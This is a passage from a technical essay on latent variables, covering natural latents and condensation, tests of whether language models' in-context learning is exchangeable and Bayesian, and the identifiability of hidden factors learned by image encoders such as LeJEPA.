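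Another approach is to require the latent to stay natural when the weights of a mixture change. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) proves that such a latent is natural for each distribution in the mixture. Both latents in the channel example fail this requirement. The million bits can't be recovered from the output when the broken channel has a substantial probability, and the constant explains nothing when the working channel has a substantial probability.

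### Condensation

A natural latent has to be present in every part of the data. Suppose we split each of the two coins' 200 tosses into two batches of 100, giving four batches in total. Any mediator must then specify both coins' kinds, but the first coin's batches reveal nothing about the second coin. So the four batches have no natural latent, although anyone looking at them would describe them in terms of two coins.

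Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers such cases by allowing many latents, each with its own scope. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little as possible. If questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations, putting that material in its own notebook, tagged with both subjects, saves the clerk from carrying it twice when a visitor asks about both.

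In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are given variables. The latents tagged with a given variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives the example of words in a text. The text's topic can be tagged with every word, but knowing that the topic is "animals" isn't enough to tell whether a word was "cat" or "dog", so each word also needs a latent of its own.

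For any set of questions, the simple score is the sum of the entropies of all the latents the clerk would fetch. The conditioned score is lower because it counts only the entropy each latent adds to those with a wider scope, which the clerk has already fetched. Neither score can be less than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the conditioned score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

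Take 100 tosses of a coin from the bag with biases 1/4 and 3/4, and treat each toss as a separate question. One option is to have a shared latent for the kind of coin, which contains one bit, and a private latent for each toss, which adds 0.81 bits. A question about all 100 tosses then has a score of 82.1 bits, which is almost exactly the minimum, but a question about one toss has a score of 1.81 bits, even though its answer contains only one bit. Without the shared latent, a question about one toss has a perfect score of one bit, but a question about all 100 has a score of 100 bits. The shared latent lowers the score only for questions about six or more tosses.

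With two batches as the given variables, one shared latent Λ and a private latent for the rest of each batch, the score exceeds the minimum by

$$H(\Lambda|X_1)\ \text{ for the first batch alone},\qquad H(\Lambda|X_1,X_2)+I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)\ \text{ for both.}$$

The excess for one batch is the redundancy error of a natural latent, and the excess for both batches includes the mediation error. So in this simple case, the condensation is nearly perfect if and only if Λ is close to a natural latent.

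For the four batches from two coins, a nearly perfect condensation has one latent for each coin, with that coin's two batches as its scope.

### Translating one condensation into another

Under Eisenstat's theorem, if two agents both condense the same given variables perfectly, their latents correspond. For any scope, each agent's latents with that scope or a wider one determine the other agent's latents with those scopes. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the correspondence is approximate. So anyone else who condenses the four batches well must have a latent for the first coin's two batches that identifies the kind of coin.

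Both theories require the agents to agree on the distribution of the data and on its division into variables. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because dividing up observations already imposes concepts on them. The theory of natural latents requires only that Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator. Condensation requires both agents to organize their latents efficiently, but it can match a whole system of latents, including ones that concern only part of the data.

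A perfect condensation doesn't always exist, even approximately. One counterexample consists of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as a bit, and a third bit that is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a perfect condensation can't contain a latent that two of them share. Each bit then needs a private latent of one bit, for a total of three bits, but the joint entropy is only two bits because any two of the bits determine the third.

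Demski also questions the assumptions about retrieval. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and both assumptions are hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible. The theory also ignores the computation needed to get from the notebooks to an answer. The translation theorem therefore shows that efficient filing systems must be alike, but not whether people or machines file their knowledge this way.

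*Research directions in condensation* looks for weaker conditions that would still give a useful correspondence. In "almost perfect" condensation, a latent only has to be recoverable from enough of the variables in its scope, rather than from any one of them. Suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two dice. No single observation reveals a die's bias, but many observations involving that die can, if the pairings are varied enough. If the latents' scopes also differ enough from one another, two agents' latents should match one to one.

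Without that separation, the match is looser. Suppose two people summarize the path of a random walk by recording its position at a few moments, then at more moments in between, and so on at ever finer intervals. If they choose different moments, their records may have no values in common. But a few of the second person's records, from a slightly finer level, are enough to estimate any one of the first person's with reasonable confidence. The reverse is also true, so the two can translate between their descriptions.

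## Language models given examples in arbitrary order

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. To have it sort customer reviews, a user can put twenty labelled reviews in the prompt and ask for the label of another. The model often learns the task from these examples without any change to its internal settings, which is called in-context learning. The order of the reviews usually doesn't matter, so the user can treat them as exchangeable. If the model also treats them as exchangeable, its predictions imply a latent variable, even though nobody built one into it.

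### From forecasts to a mixing measure

Suppose a program forecasts coin tosses. After h heads in N tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next toss, just like someone with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The program itself contains no coin, bias or prior. But we can multiply its forecasts to get the probability of any string. For N tosses with s heads, the product is

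$$\frac{s!\,(N-s)!}{(N+1)!}.$$

The heads contribute the factors 1 to s to the numerator, wherever they fall in the string, and the tails contribute 1 to N − s. The denominators run from 2 to N + 1. So the probability of a string of any length doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, and by de Finetti's theorem exactly one mixing measure G gives these probabilities. A run of k heads has probability 1/(k + 1), which is the kth moment of the uniform distribution, so G is uniform.

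The first step works for any predictor. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) notes that a predictor's forecasts for every possible history define exactly one distribution over infinite sequences. Exchangeability is harder to obtain because few known forecasting rules guarantee it.

### Letting the predictor continue

We can also sample from G without any algebra. The program draws a first toss from its forecast, adds the result to the history, and repeats. The fraction of heads in a very long run is one draw from G, and each restart gives another. With this rule, every number of heads from 0 to N is equally likely after N tosses, so the fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

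If the program starts from real data, the long-run fractions are draws from the posterior. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, their density is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)²⁷, with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.06.

Statisticians call this procedure predictive resampling. *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Analysis* (2022) traces the procedure's inspiration to the Pólya urn, and *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) identifies forerunners in 1960s work on finite populations. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that the procedure gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the sequence is exchangeable, by an argument that goes back to Doob.

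In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) applied it to small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They trained one on tosses of coins whose biases they drew uniformly. The fraction of heads in its continuations was distributed nearly uniformly when the prompt was empty, and closely followed the density above when the prompt was a string with 5 ones and 27 zeros.

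They also trained networks on sequences from a fixed set of K hidden types, such as K different twelve-sided dice. With eight dice, the recovered prior matched those eight. As K grew, the networks' posteriors became less like those of someone who knows the K dice and more like those of someone who considers every possible die, although knowing the K dice would give better predictions of the training data. With 32 dice, the network first resembled someone who considers every possible die and then, with further training, someone who knows the 32. So a network's implied mixing measure can differ from the one that produced its training data and can change during training.

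This method assumes that the trained network's forecasts are exchangeable, or become nearly exchangeable in a long continuation. Aswadi and colleagues say this assumption is hard to verify. In a regression task with unfamiliar prompts, the samples matched neither person's posterior, and they could not tell whether the mismatch came from the network or the assumption. They also don't know whether the method transfers to large language models.

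### Forgetting and the context window

A small change to the coin program can make its predictions inconsistent with repeatedly tossing a coin drawn from a bag. Suppose the program starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and each new toss reduces the weight of everything earlier by a tenth. HHT then has probability 0.078 and THH has probability 0.083. Any mixing measure would give these two sequences the same probability, so none fits.

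The forecast still stays the same on average, because each head raises it, each tail lowers it, and the program's own probabilities make the two movements cancel. But every toss moves the forecast about a tenth of the way toward the latest result, so in a long continuation it can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Eventually the program produces almost nothing but heads or almost nothing but tails.

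A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose the coin program has a similar limit and applies its original rule to only the last 100 tosses. Its forecasts stay the same until the run exceeds 100 tosses. After that, early results drop out, and the imaginary head and tail keep pulling the forecast toward 1/2. An early surplus of heads fades over a few thousand tosses, and the fraction of heads converges to 1/2 in every run. Someone who sampled very long continuations would wrongly conclude that the program treats every coin as fair.

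| What the program uses | Does order matter? | Average forecast as it continues | Fraction of heads in an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tosses equally | No | Constant | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| All tosses, older ones discounted | Yes | Constant | 0 or 1 |
| The last 100 tosses | Yes, after 100 tosses | Drifts toward 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the model instead stops at the end of its window, its forecasts define only a finite sequence. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 1,000 reviews of 100 tokens each. If the model is exchangeable within that window, its distribution over ten reviews is within 0.045 of some mixture, as with ten draws from an urn of 1,000 balls, but other mixtures may also fit.

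Short continuations also give a noisier estimate of the latent variable. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the original program's posterior for the bias has a standard deviation of 0.07. The fraction of heads in the next 25 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.12, because it also reflects the randomness of those tosses.

### Topics in a language model's activations

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. A document stays coherent over long stretches, so a model that predicts it well has to infer what its parts have in common. The model could infer what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way.

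In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for such a latent variable inside the models. Word order matters in text, but they argued that it matters little for a document's topics. They used a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, in which each document has its own mix of topics and each word comes from one of those topics.

They first generated 10,000 documents, each with 100 words drawn in random order from five artificial topics, and trained a small transformer to predict the next word. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict each document's topic mix from the transformer's internal activations. The probe identified the largest topic in 83% of documents when a few topics dominated each document, and in 71% when the mixes were more even. A topic model fitted directly to the documents identified it in 87% and 80%, respectively.

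But a probe trained jointly with simple word vectors to recover topics got 86% and 79%. Single words reveal a lot about a topic, so the transformer might have only passed on the words, and the probe might have inferred the topics from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained five transformers, each on documents from a different set of topics, and tested each on all five sets. If the probe had been inferring the topics, each transformer should have done well on every set, but each did well only on its own.

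For real text, the probe's targets were the topic mixes that a fitted topic model with 20 topics assigned to each document. A probe on the best language model agreed with the topic model on the largest topic in 63% of newsgroup posts and 88.5% of Wikipedia articles. A probe on an untrained network agreed in 27% and 58%. Training adds a good deal of topic information, but a probe can reach much of the Wikipedia score without it. These scores measure agreement with one topic model, which may not divide text into topics the way a language model does.

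### The martingale tests

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the models' forecasts directly. In its motivating example, a company has results for half of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The model learns nothing about the drug from results it has made up, so on average those results should not change its forecast for the next patient. This is the martingale property, and every exchangeable predictor has it.

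The main test used coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The prompt described the tosses as independent, with an unknown probability, and listed the results so far. In the version with 50 observed tosses, each model generated 200 continuations of 25 or 100 further tosses. Falck and colleagues compared the average result in the first and second halves of each continuation. They also checked whether a toss was as strongly related to distant tosses as to the next one, as it should be if order doesn't matter. For comparison, they simulated continuations from a Bayesian forecaster with a uniform prior, whose forecasts are identical to the coin program's.

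With 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian's 95% range, although GPT-4 did not for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 further tosses, models fell outside the range more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with draws from a Gaussian distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test with written records of patients' fevers and diagnoses. As the number of observed tosses grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

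Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long continuations are weaker evidence for this than the short ones, because occasional lapses add up. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss has a 22% chance of at least one within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers for this reason. But drift makes the continuations unreliable as samples from a posterior, whatever its cause.

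A model can also pass the coin test without being exchangeable. The program that discounts older tosses has the martingale property, so neither quantity in the test would differ from zero on average. The test could not measure how much the order of the prompt matters, because Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed tosses for each continuation.

### Newer models and the order of examples

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave coin tosses to models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. All of them favored heads before seeing any results. Telling the base models the coin's bias had little effect, but listing tosses moved their forecasts toward that bias. When the bias switched from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses, the forecasts resembled those of a Bayesian who discounts older results. Discounting is sensible when a coin has just changed,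 so this doesn't show how the models would treat a stable coin.

Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. In Gupta and colleagues' coin test, models of up to 12 billion parameters from one family did not improve with size.

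In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question many times in a row, showing it its earlier answers each time. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

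The most direct test is to shuffle the items in the prompt. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items, split 1,100 to 900 between two labels, and asked which label applied to more items. They used only items that two of the models could label correctly when given one at a time. They tried seven orderings of each list.

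Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orderings. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. Models usually did best when all the items with the majority label came first. Each gap comes from only about 30 runs per ordering, and picking the best and worst of seven would create a gap of roughly 20 points by chance, but the observed gaps are much larger and follow a consistent pattern. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 rarely finished within the output limit, so their figures mean little.)

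Prompts that told the models to consider every item, or to count in groups, did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mostly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. This suggests that the models often failed because they didn't go through the whole list, rather than because they weighed the evidence badly. Naming a majority is also a different task from forecasting the next item. But the models' answers changed with the order of the items, which would not happen in a system that treated the items as exchangeable.

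Training can teach a model when the order of examples matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then reshuffled the earlier trials 50 times. The predictions barely changed in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the order of earlier trials carried no information. They did change, as they should, in an experiment where people chose between payments at different times, since each offer depended on the previous answer.

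### What an order effect costs

A model's forecasts can depend on the order of its examples and still be good. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.60, and the model gives 0.55 for one ordering and 0.65 for another. The model is not exchangeable, but the relative entropy from the correct forecast to the model's is only about 0.008 bits on average.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, separate this cost from other errors. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast for ordering g, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over orderings. If D is relative entropy, then

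$$\text{average of } D(b\,\|\,q_g)=D(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where J is never negative and is zero only if the order makes no difference. In the example, the average forecast is exactly right, so J accounts for the whole 0.008 bits.

After 256 tosses, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had losses 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than a Bayesian's. (Each forecast was first mixed with a 1% share of an even forecast, to avoid probabilities near zero.) On a general-knowledge test with eight examples per prompt, averaging the 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts over 16 orderings reduced its loss by only 0.003 bits per question. Averaging reduced the loss more, by about 0.15 bits per token, when the model answered questions from several retrieved passages.

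Chlon and colleagues trace the order effect to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each token's place in the text. Small transformers they trained without it gave the same forecasts for every ordering, apart from rounding error. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position numbers within each example reduced the variance across orderings by a factor of 21, with a small loss of accuracy. But when the first example had a special meaning, the same change made the forecasts much worse.

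### Forecasts, latent variables and what the network stores

Good forecasts are therefore not evidence that one latent variable explains all of a model's predictions. The Qwen models' forecasts of coin tosses are close to a Bayesian's, but they depend on the order of the tosses, so no mixing measure reproduces them exactly. The match is also weak evidence about the prior, since almost any reasonable prior gives the same forecast after 256 tosses. Short prompts are more informative. After four tosses, the order-averaged forecasts were clearly closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequency of heads, which assigns zero probability to any result that hasn't yet occurred. But they barely distinguished the Bayesian reference from the coin program's rule, which corresponds to a slightly different prior.

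Conversely, predictions can be perfectly consistent with a latent variable and still be poor. A program that always forecasts 1/2 is exchangeable, and its mixing measure puts all its weight on a fair coin. It will do badly on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

Neither property shows what a network stores. The original coin program behaves as if it had a distribution over biases, but it stores only the number of heads and the number of tosses. These two numbers determine the posterior, so a network that forecasts the same way needs to store nothing else. Someone who finds the distribution of the bias inside such a network may have found only these counts.

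Chlon and colleagues found that linear probes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B explained 99.98% of the variance in the number of heads and the number of tosses. The probes explained less of the variance in the fraction of heads, 90% for Qwen and 78% for Llama.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Chlon and colleagues tested whether Qwen uses the count. They ran the model on two prompts with different counts and copied part of its activations from one run into the other. Copying the part they had identified as carrying the count restored 85 to 88% of the difference between the two forecasts, measured in the model's scores for the possible results, while copying random parts of the same size restored none. The model therefore uses something like a running count, although its forecasts also depend on the order of the heads and tails.

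## Networks that infer a hidden state from images

A fixed camera photographs a table, and only the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp change between photographs. A decoder is a function that turns these two factors into an image. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. Some robots plan their movements using such numbers, so it matters how the numbers relate to the cup and the lamp.

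In many of the earlier cases, a known rule connected the latent variable to the data. A coin's bias is its chance of heads, and a blood-pressure reading is the true pressure plus noise. With images, the decoder, which is the rule that turns a hidden state into a photograph, is unknown, and each photograph shows a new state. Even the exact distribution of photographs therefore doesn't determine the factors that make up the state.

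### Rotating the hidden factors

Let z₁ be the cup's position and z₂ the lamp's brightness, and let them be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A second decoder could rotate them back and then apply the first decoder, so the two models give exactly the same distribution of photographs. But raising u₁ by one unit both moves the cup and brightens the lamp, each by 0.71 units.

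In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace this problem to factor analysis, in which each observed quantity is a weighted sum of hidden factors. With ten factors and ten observed quantities, there are 100 unknown weights. If the factors are Gaussian, the data provide only 55 variances and covariances to determine those weights.

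When the decoder is a weighted sum, independent factors can be identified if they are not Gaussian. For example, the values of two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the new factors u₁ and u₂ are no longer independent, because an extreme value of u₁ forces u₂ to be near zero. Independent component analysis uses this fact to recover the original factors, except for their order, signs and scales.

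### Decoders of any shape

If the decoder can have any shape, knowing that the factors aren't Gaussian no longer helps identify them. For example, we can convert two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, to standard Gaussian variables by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert the results back. The state (0.9, 0.5) first becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The new factors are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones. Every angle of rotation gives another pair. Because a decoder can reverse these steps and produce the same photographs from any of these pairs, we can't tell from the photographs which pair is the real one.

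*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the decoder is unrestricted. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) showed that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible remixings keep the distribution the same while making every new factor depend on every old one. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) points out that variational autoencoders, which learn an encoder and a decoder together, have this problem if they assume the same distribution of factors for every image.

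Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 such networks, using six methods and seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the method did, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good networks without knowing the true factors. They left open the possibility that the task can be done, since real images may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method has to assume that structure, because it can't be inferred from the distribution of images alone.

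### Photographs from several rooms

Grouping the photographs by room can supply the missing information. Suppose the same decoder applies to a second room, but the variance of the cup's position there is 4 instead of 1. The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ then have a correlation of −0.6 in that room. If we assume the true factors are independent in every room, this correlation rules out the rotated pair. But if the variance of the brightness had also risen to 4, the rotated factors would have stayed independent.

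So the rooms have to differ in enough ways. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, explain a general condition from a method called time-contrastive learning. With d factors, the method needs at least d + 1 environments. Each environment is described by a list of d numbers, one for how each factor is distributed there, and the differences between the first environment's list and the others must point in d independent directions. For the cup and the lamp, this means at least three suitably different rooms. Segments of a video can also serve as environments if the factors' distributions change over time.

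Under further conditions on the network, this recovers each factor up to a nonlinear change of scale. One output might be the cube of the lamp's brightness, but would not also depend on the cup.

The photographs of each room form an exchangeable group, and the room's settings are the latent variable they share. Three rooms with many photographs each can be enough to find the decoder, because the decoder is the same in every room. Learning how the settings vary across rooms in general would still take many rooms.

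Identifying factors that influence one another, such as the temperature and a thermostat that responds to it, requires a different kind of data. Reizinger and colleagues cite a result by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis that d interventions can identify d such variables, also up to a nonlinear change of scale for each variable. Each intervention changes how one variable responds to its causes, and the result doesn't require knowing which variable that is. Reizinger and colleagues show that, in some models, d + 1 interventions can identify both the variables and the independent sources of noise behind them, where separate methods would use 2d + 1.

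### Telling cause from effect

Groups can also show which of two observed variables causes the other. Let X be whether a hospital patient has a certain symptom and Y whether a doctor makes a certain diagnosis. If all patients are independent draws from one distribution, we can write that distribution as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). Both forms fit equally well, so we can't tell from the data which variable causes the other.

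Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, replace independence with exchangeability. They add the condition that once we know the first N patients' symptoms, the next patient's symptom tells us nothing more about the first N diagnoses. For variables with two values, they prove that an infinite sequence of this kind has the form

$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_N,y_N)=E_\theta\Big[\prod_{n}P(x_n|\theta)\Big]\times E_\psi\Big[\prod_{n}P(y_n|x_n,\psi)\Big].$$

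The formula now averages separately over two latent variables. θ is how common the symptom is at a hospital, and ψ is how the doctors there diagnose. θ and ψ are independent across hospitals.

For example, suppose 20% of patients have the symptom at half of all hospitals and 80% have it at the other half. Doctors everywhere diagnose 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. Someone who mistakes the diagnosis for the cause will find that 26% of patients at the first kind of hospital are diagnosed, and 69% of those diagnosed have the symptom. At the second kind, 74% are diagnosed, and 97% of those have the symptom. In their model, the diagnosis rate and the share of diagnosed patients with the symptom always change together, although they should be independent. Reizinger and colleagues prove that varying either θ or ψ is enough, and here θ varies.

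Two hospitals could show this pattern by chance, so this approach needs many environments, though each can have few observations. In simulations, Guo and colleagues used two observations from each environment. They tested whether X in the first observation gave any information about Y in the second beyond what X in the second already gave. As the number of environments rose from 100 to 4,000, their method's accuracy approached 100%. They used 10,000 environments for three variables and 100,000 for four. The method assumes that no hidden common cause affects the variables.

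Real data often come as a single group. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) studies a standard collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, such as the altitude and temperature of cities, where each pair is one draw of θ and ψ. A network trained only on synthetic datasets with varied mechanisms did about as well on the real pairs as the best existing methods. The synthetic datasets replace the missing groups, so the network's outputs depend on how realistic those datasets are.

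### Learning from pairs of images

A video provides pairs of related images without anyone labeling rooms or intervening. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, trains an encoder on such pairs without using a decoder to reconstruct the images. It trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for the two images in a pair, and to make the outputs across all images follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Without the second objective, the encoder could give every image the same output.

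Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when the outputs match the hidden factors. They assume d independent Gaussian factors, which change between the first image and the second by

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. A pair of this kind is a group of two exchangeable observations. The same distribution would arise if the two states shared a hidden quantity and each added its own noise.

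Let h(z) be the encoder's output for an image of state z. Training then amounts to

$$\text{minimize }E\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Because each output has variance 1, this is the same as making each output as strongly correlated as possible between the two images. For Gaussian factors, any function splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across a pair, these parts have correlations ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, which are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. An output with any nonlinear part is therefore less correlated than a linear one. So the best encoder is linear in the true factors, and the Gaussian condition requires it to be a rotation of them, possibly with a reflection.

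Pairs of images can rule out distortions that single images can't. For example, if a swirl turns each state around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the states still have a standard Gaussian distribution. But the swirl is nonlinear, so it reduces the correlation within pairs. Klindt and colleagues scrambled two factors in this way, and LeJEPA recovered them up to a rotation.

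They also prove a converse for worlds where the factors are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by adding independent noise. If the best encoder is always linear, the factors must be Gaussian. With other distributions, the most predictable function of a factor always increases with the factor, but not linearly. In ordinary independent component analysis, by contrast, Gaussian factors are the ones that can't be separated.

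It is hard to know whether real factors are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that factors tend to be Gaussian when they add up many small influences, but concede that observations alone can't show whether they are. The answer also depends partly on the units, since matching a continuous factor's percentiles to those of a Gaussian makes it Gaussian. In the new units, though, the factor may no longer change over time in the way the theorem requires.

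### Imperfect training

Real training only approximately reaches the minimum. Let δ be how far the loss is above its minimum, and let ε measure how far the outputs' covariances are from those of independent variables with variance 1. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation Q satisfies

$$E\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.12, which is small compared with a total variance of 2 for two factors. With ρ = 0.99 and the same errors, the bound is 1.83, which is nearly useless. When the two images are almost identical, curved functions are also highly correlated across the pair, so distortion barely raises the loss.

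In simulations, Klindt and colleagues measured how well LeJEPA recovered the factors using R², the share of variance that a linear prediction explains. R² stayed above 0.999 with up to 2,048 factors. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 factors, but training on larger batches of images restored it to 0.999.

The number of factors also doesn't have to be known in advance. When there were eight factors, an encoder with fewer outputs recovered as many directions as it had outputs. With more than eight outputs, recovery leveled off, and the spread of variance across the outputs showed that the extra ones were unnecessary.

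Ordinary photographs have no known list of true factors to compare with the outputs, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether a linear readout could detect features that people had annotated. Its average accuracy was 68% with LeJEPA's outputs and 56% with raw pixels. Training made the annotated features easier to detect this way, but this is weak evidence that the network recovered a complete set of factors.

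### An arm that reaches for a target

The Reacher is a simulated robot arm with two joints, so its state consists of two angles. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of it in two ways. In the first, they drew the angles from the Gaussian process that the theorem assumes. R² was 0.67 when ρ was 0.3 and reached 0.95 when ρ was 0.9 or more.

In the second, the images came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm toward targets. The two images in a pair were between 1 and 64 frames apart. When Klindt and colleagues predicted the encoder's outputs from the true angles, R² never exceeded 0.5. At the shortest separations it was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

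The encoder kept some information about the angles. With images eight frames apart, linear predictions of the two angles from its outputs had R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. But with consecutive frames, the values were 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other.

The goal-directed data broke several of the theory's assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, one joint changed faster than the other, and the joints had limits. The experiment shows that how a robot moves during data collection can spoil recovery, but does not show which broken assumption was responsible. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

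### What actions add

A robot also needs to know what its actions do. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study states that change by

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\text{noise},$$

where a is the action, A describes how the state changes without any action, and B describes the action's effect. The encoder works as before, but a second network now predicts its next output from the current output and the action. Zhang and colleagues give one condition for recovering the state and another for recovering the effects of actions.

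The first condition concerns how predictable the factors are. In each direction of the state, the current state and action predict some share of the next state's variance. The smallest share must be larger than the square of the largest. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.85, the condition holds, because 0.9² is 0.81. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, it fails, because the square of the first factor is more predictable than the second factor. Training may then favor an encoder that represents the first factor twice and neglects the second.

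This may explain part of the Reacher result. For pairs without actions, the equivalent condition is that the smaller correlation exceeds the square of the larger. With images two frames apart, the joints' correlations were 0.999 and 0.996. The square of 0.999 is 0.998, so the condition failed, and the outputs contained almost no linear information about the second joint. With images 16 frames apart, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.963, which just meet the condition, and R² for the second joint was 0.87. The comparison is rough because it assumes Gaussian factors. In Zhang and colleagues' own simulations, errors changed smoothly across the threshold.

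The second condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose a cup's next position is 0.5 times its current position plus 0.4 times the robot's push, with some noise. If the push always equals the current position, the data show only that the next position is 0.9 times the current one, plus noise. A model that uses only the position fits these data as well as the true model, and so does one that uses only the push. If the robot then pushes equally hard in the opposite direction, the next position is on average 0.1 times the current one, but the first model predicts 0.9 times and the second −0.9 times.

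A little randomness in the pushes is enough in principle to identify their effect, but the estimate can still be poor. If the random part has standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues show that a model's error on freely varied actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the training actions, or 100 times for σ = 0.1. In their simulated planning tests, models trained on actions that varied little chose plans that ended far from the goal. With enough variation, this error almost disappeared.

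### What a rotation preserves

Rotations don't change distances, so a planner that tries to get close to a goal finds the same plan whether it uses the encoder's outputs or the true factors, provided it predicts the effects of actions correctly. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any planning objective that stays the same when the state is rotated. In the Reacher, they planned 30 movements using the encoder trained on Gaussian data, and the paths were about as short as those planned with the true joint angles. The encoder trained on goal-directed data gave longer paths.

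Rotated outputs and the true factors also determine each other, as two natural latents do. If the outputs are exact, labels for d suitably different states are enough to find the rotation.

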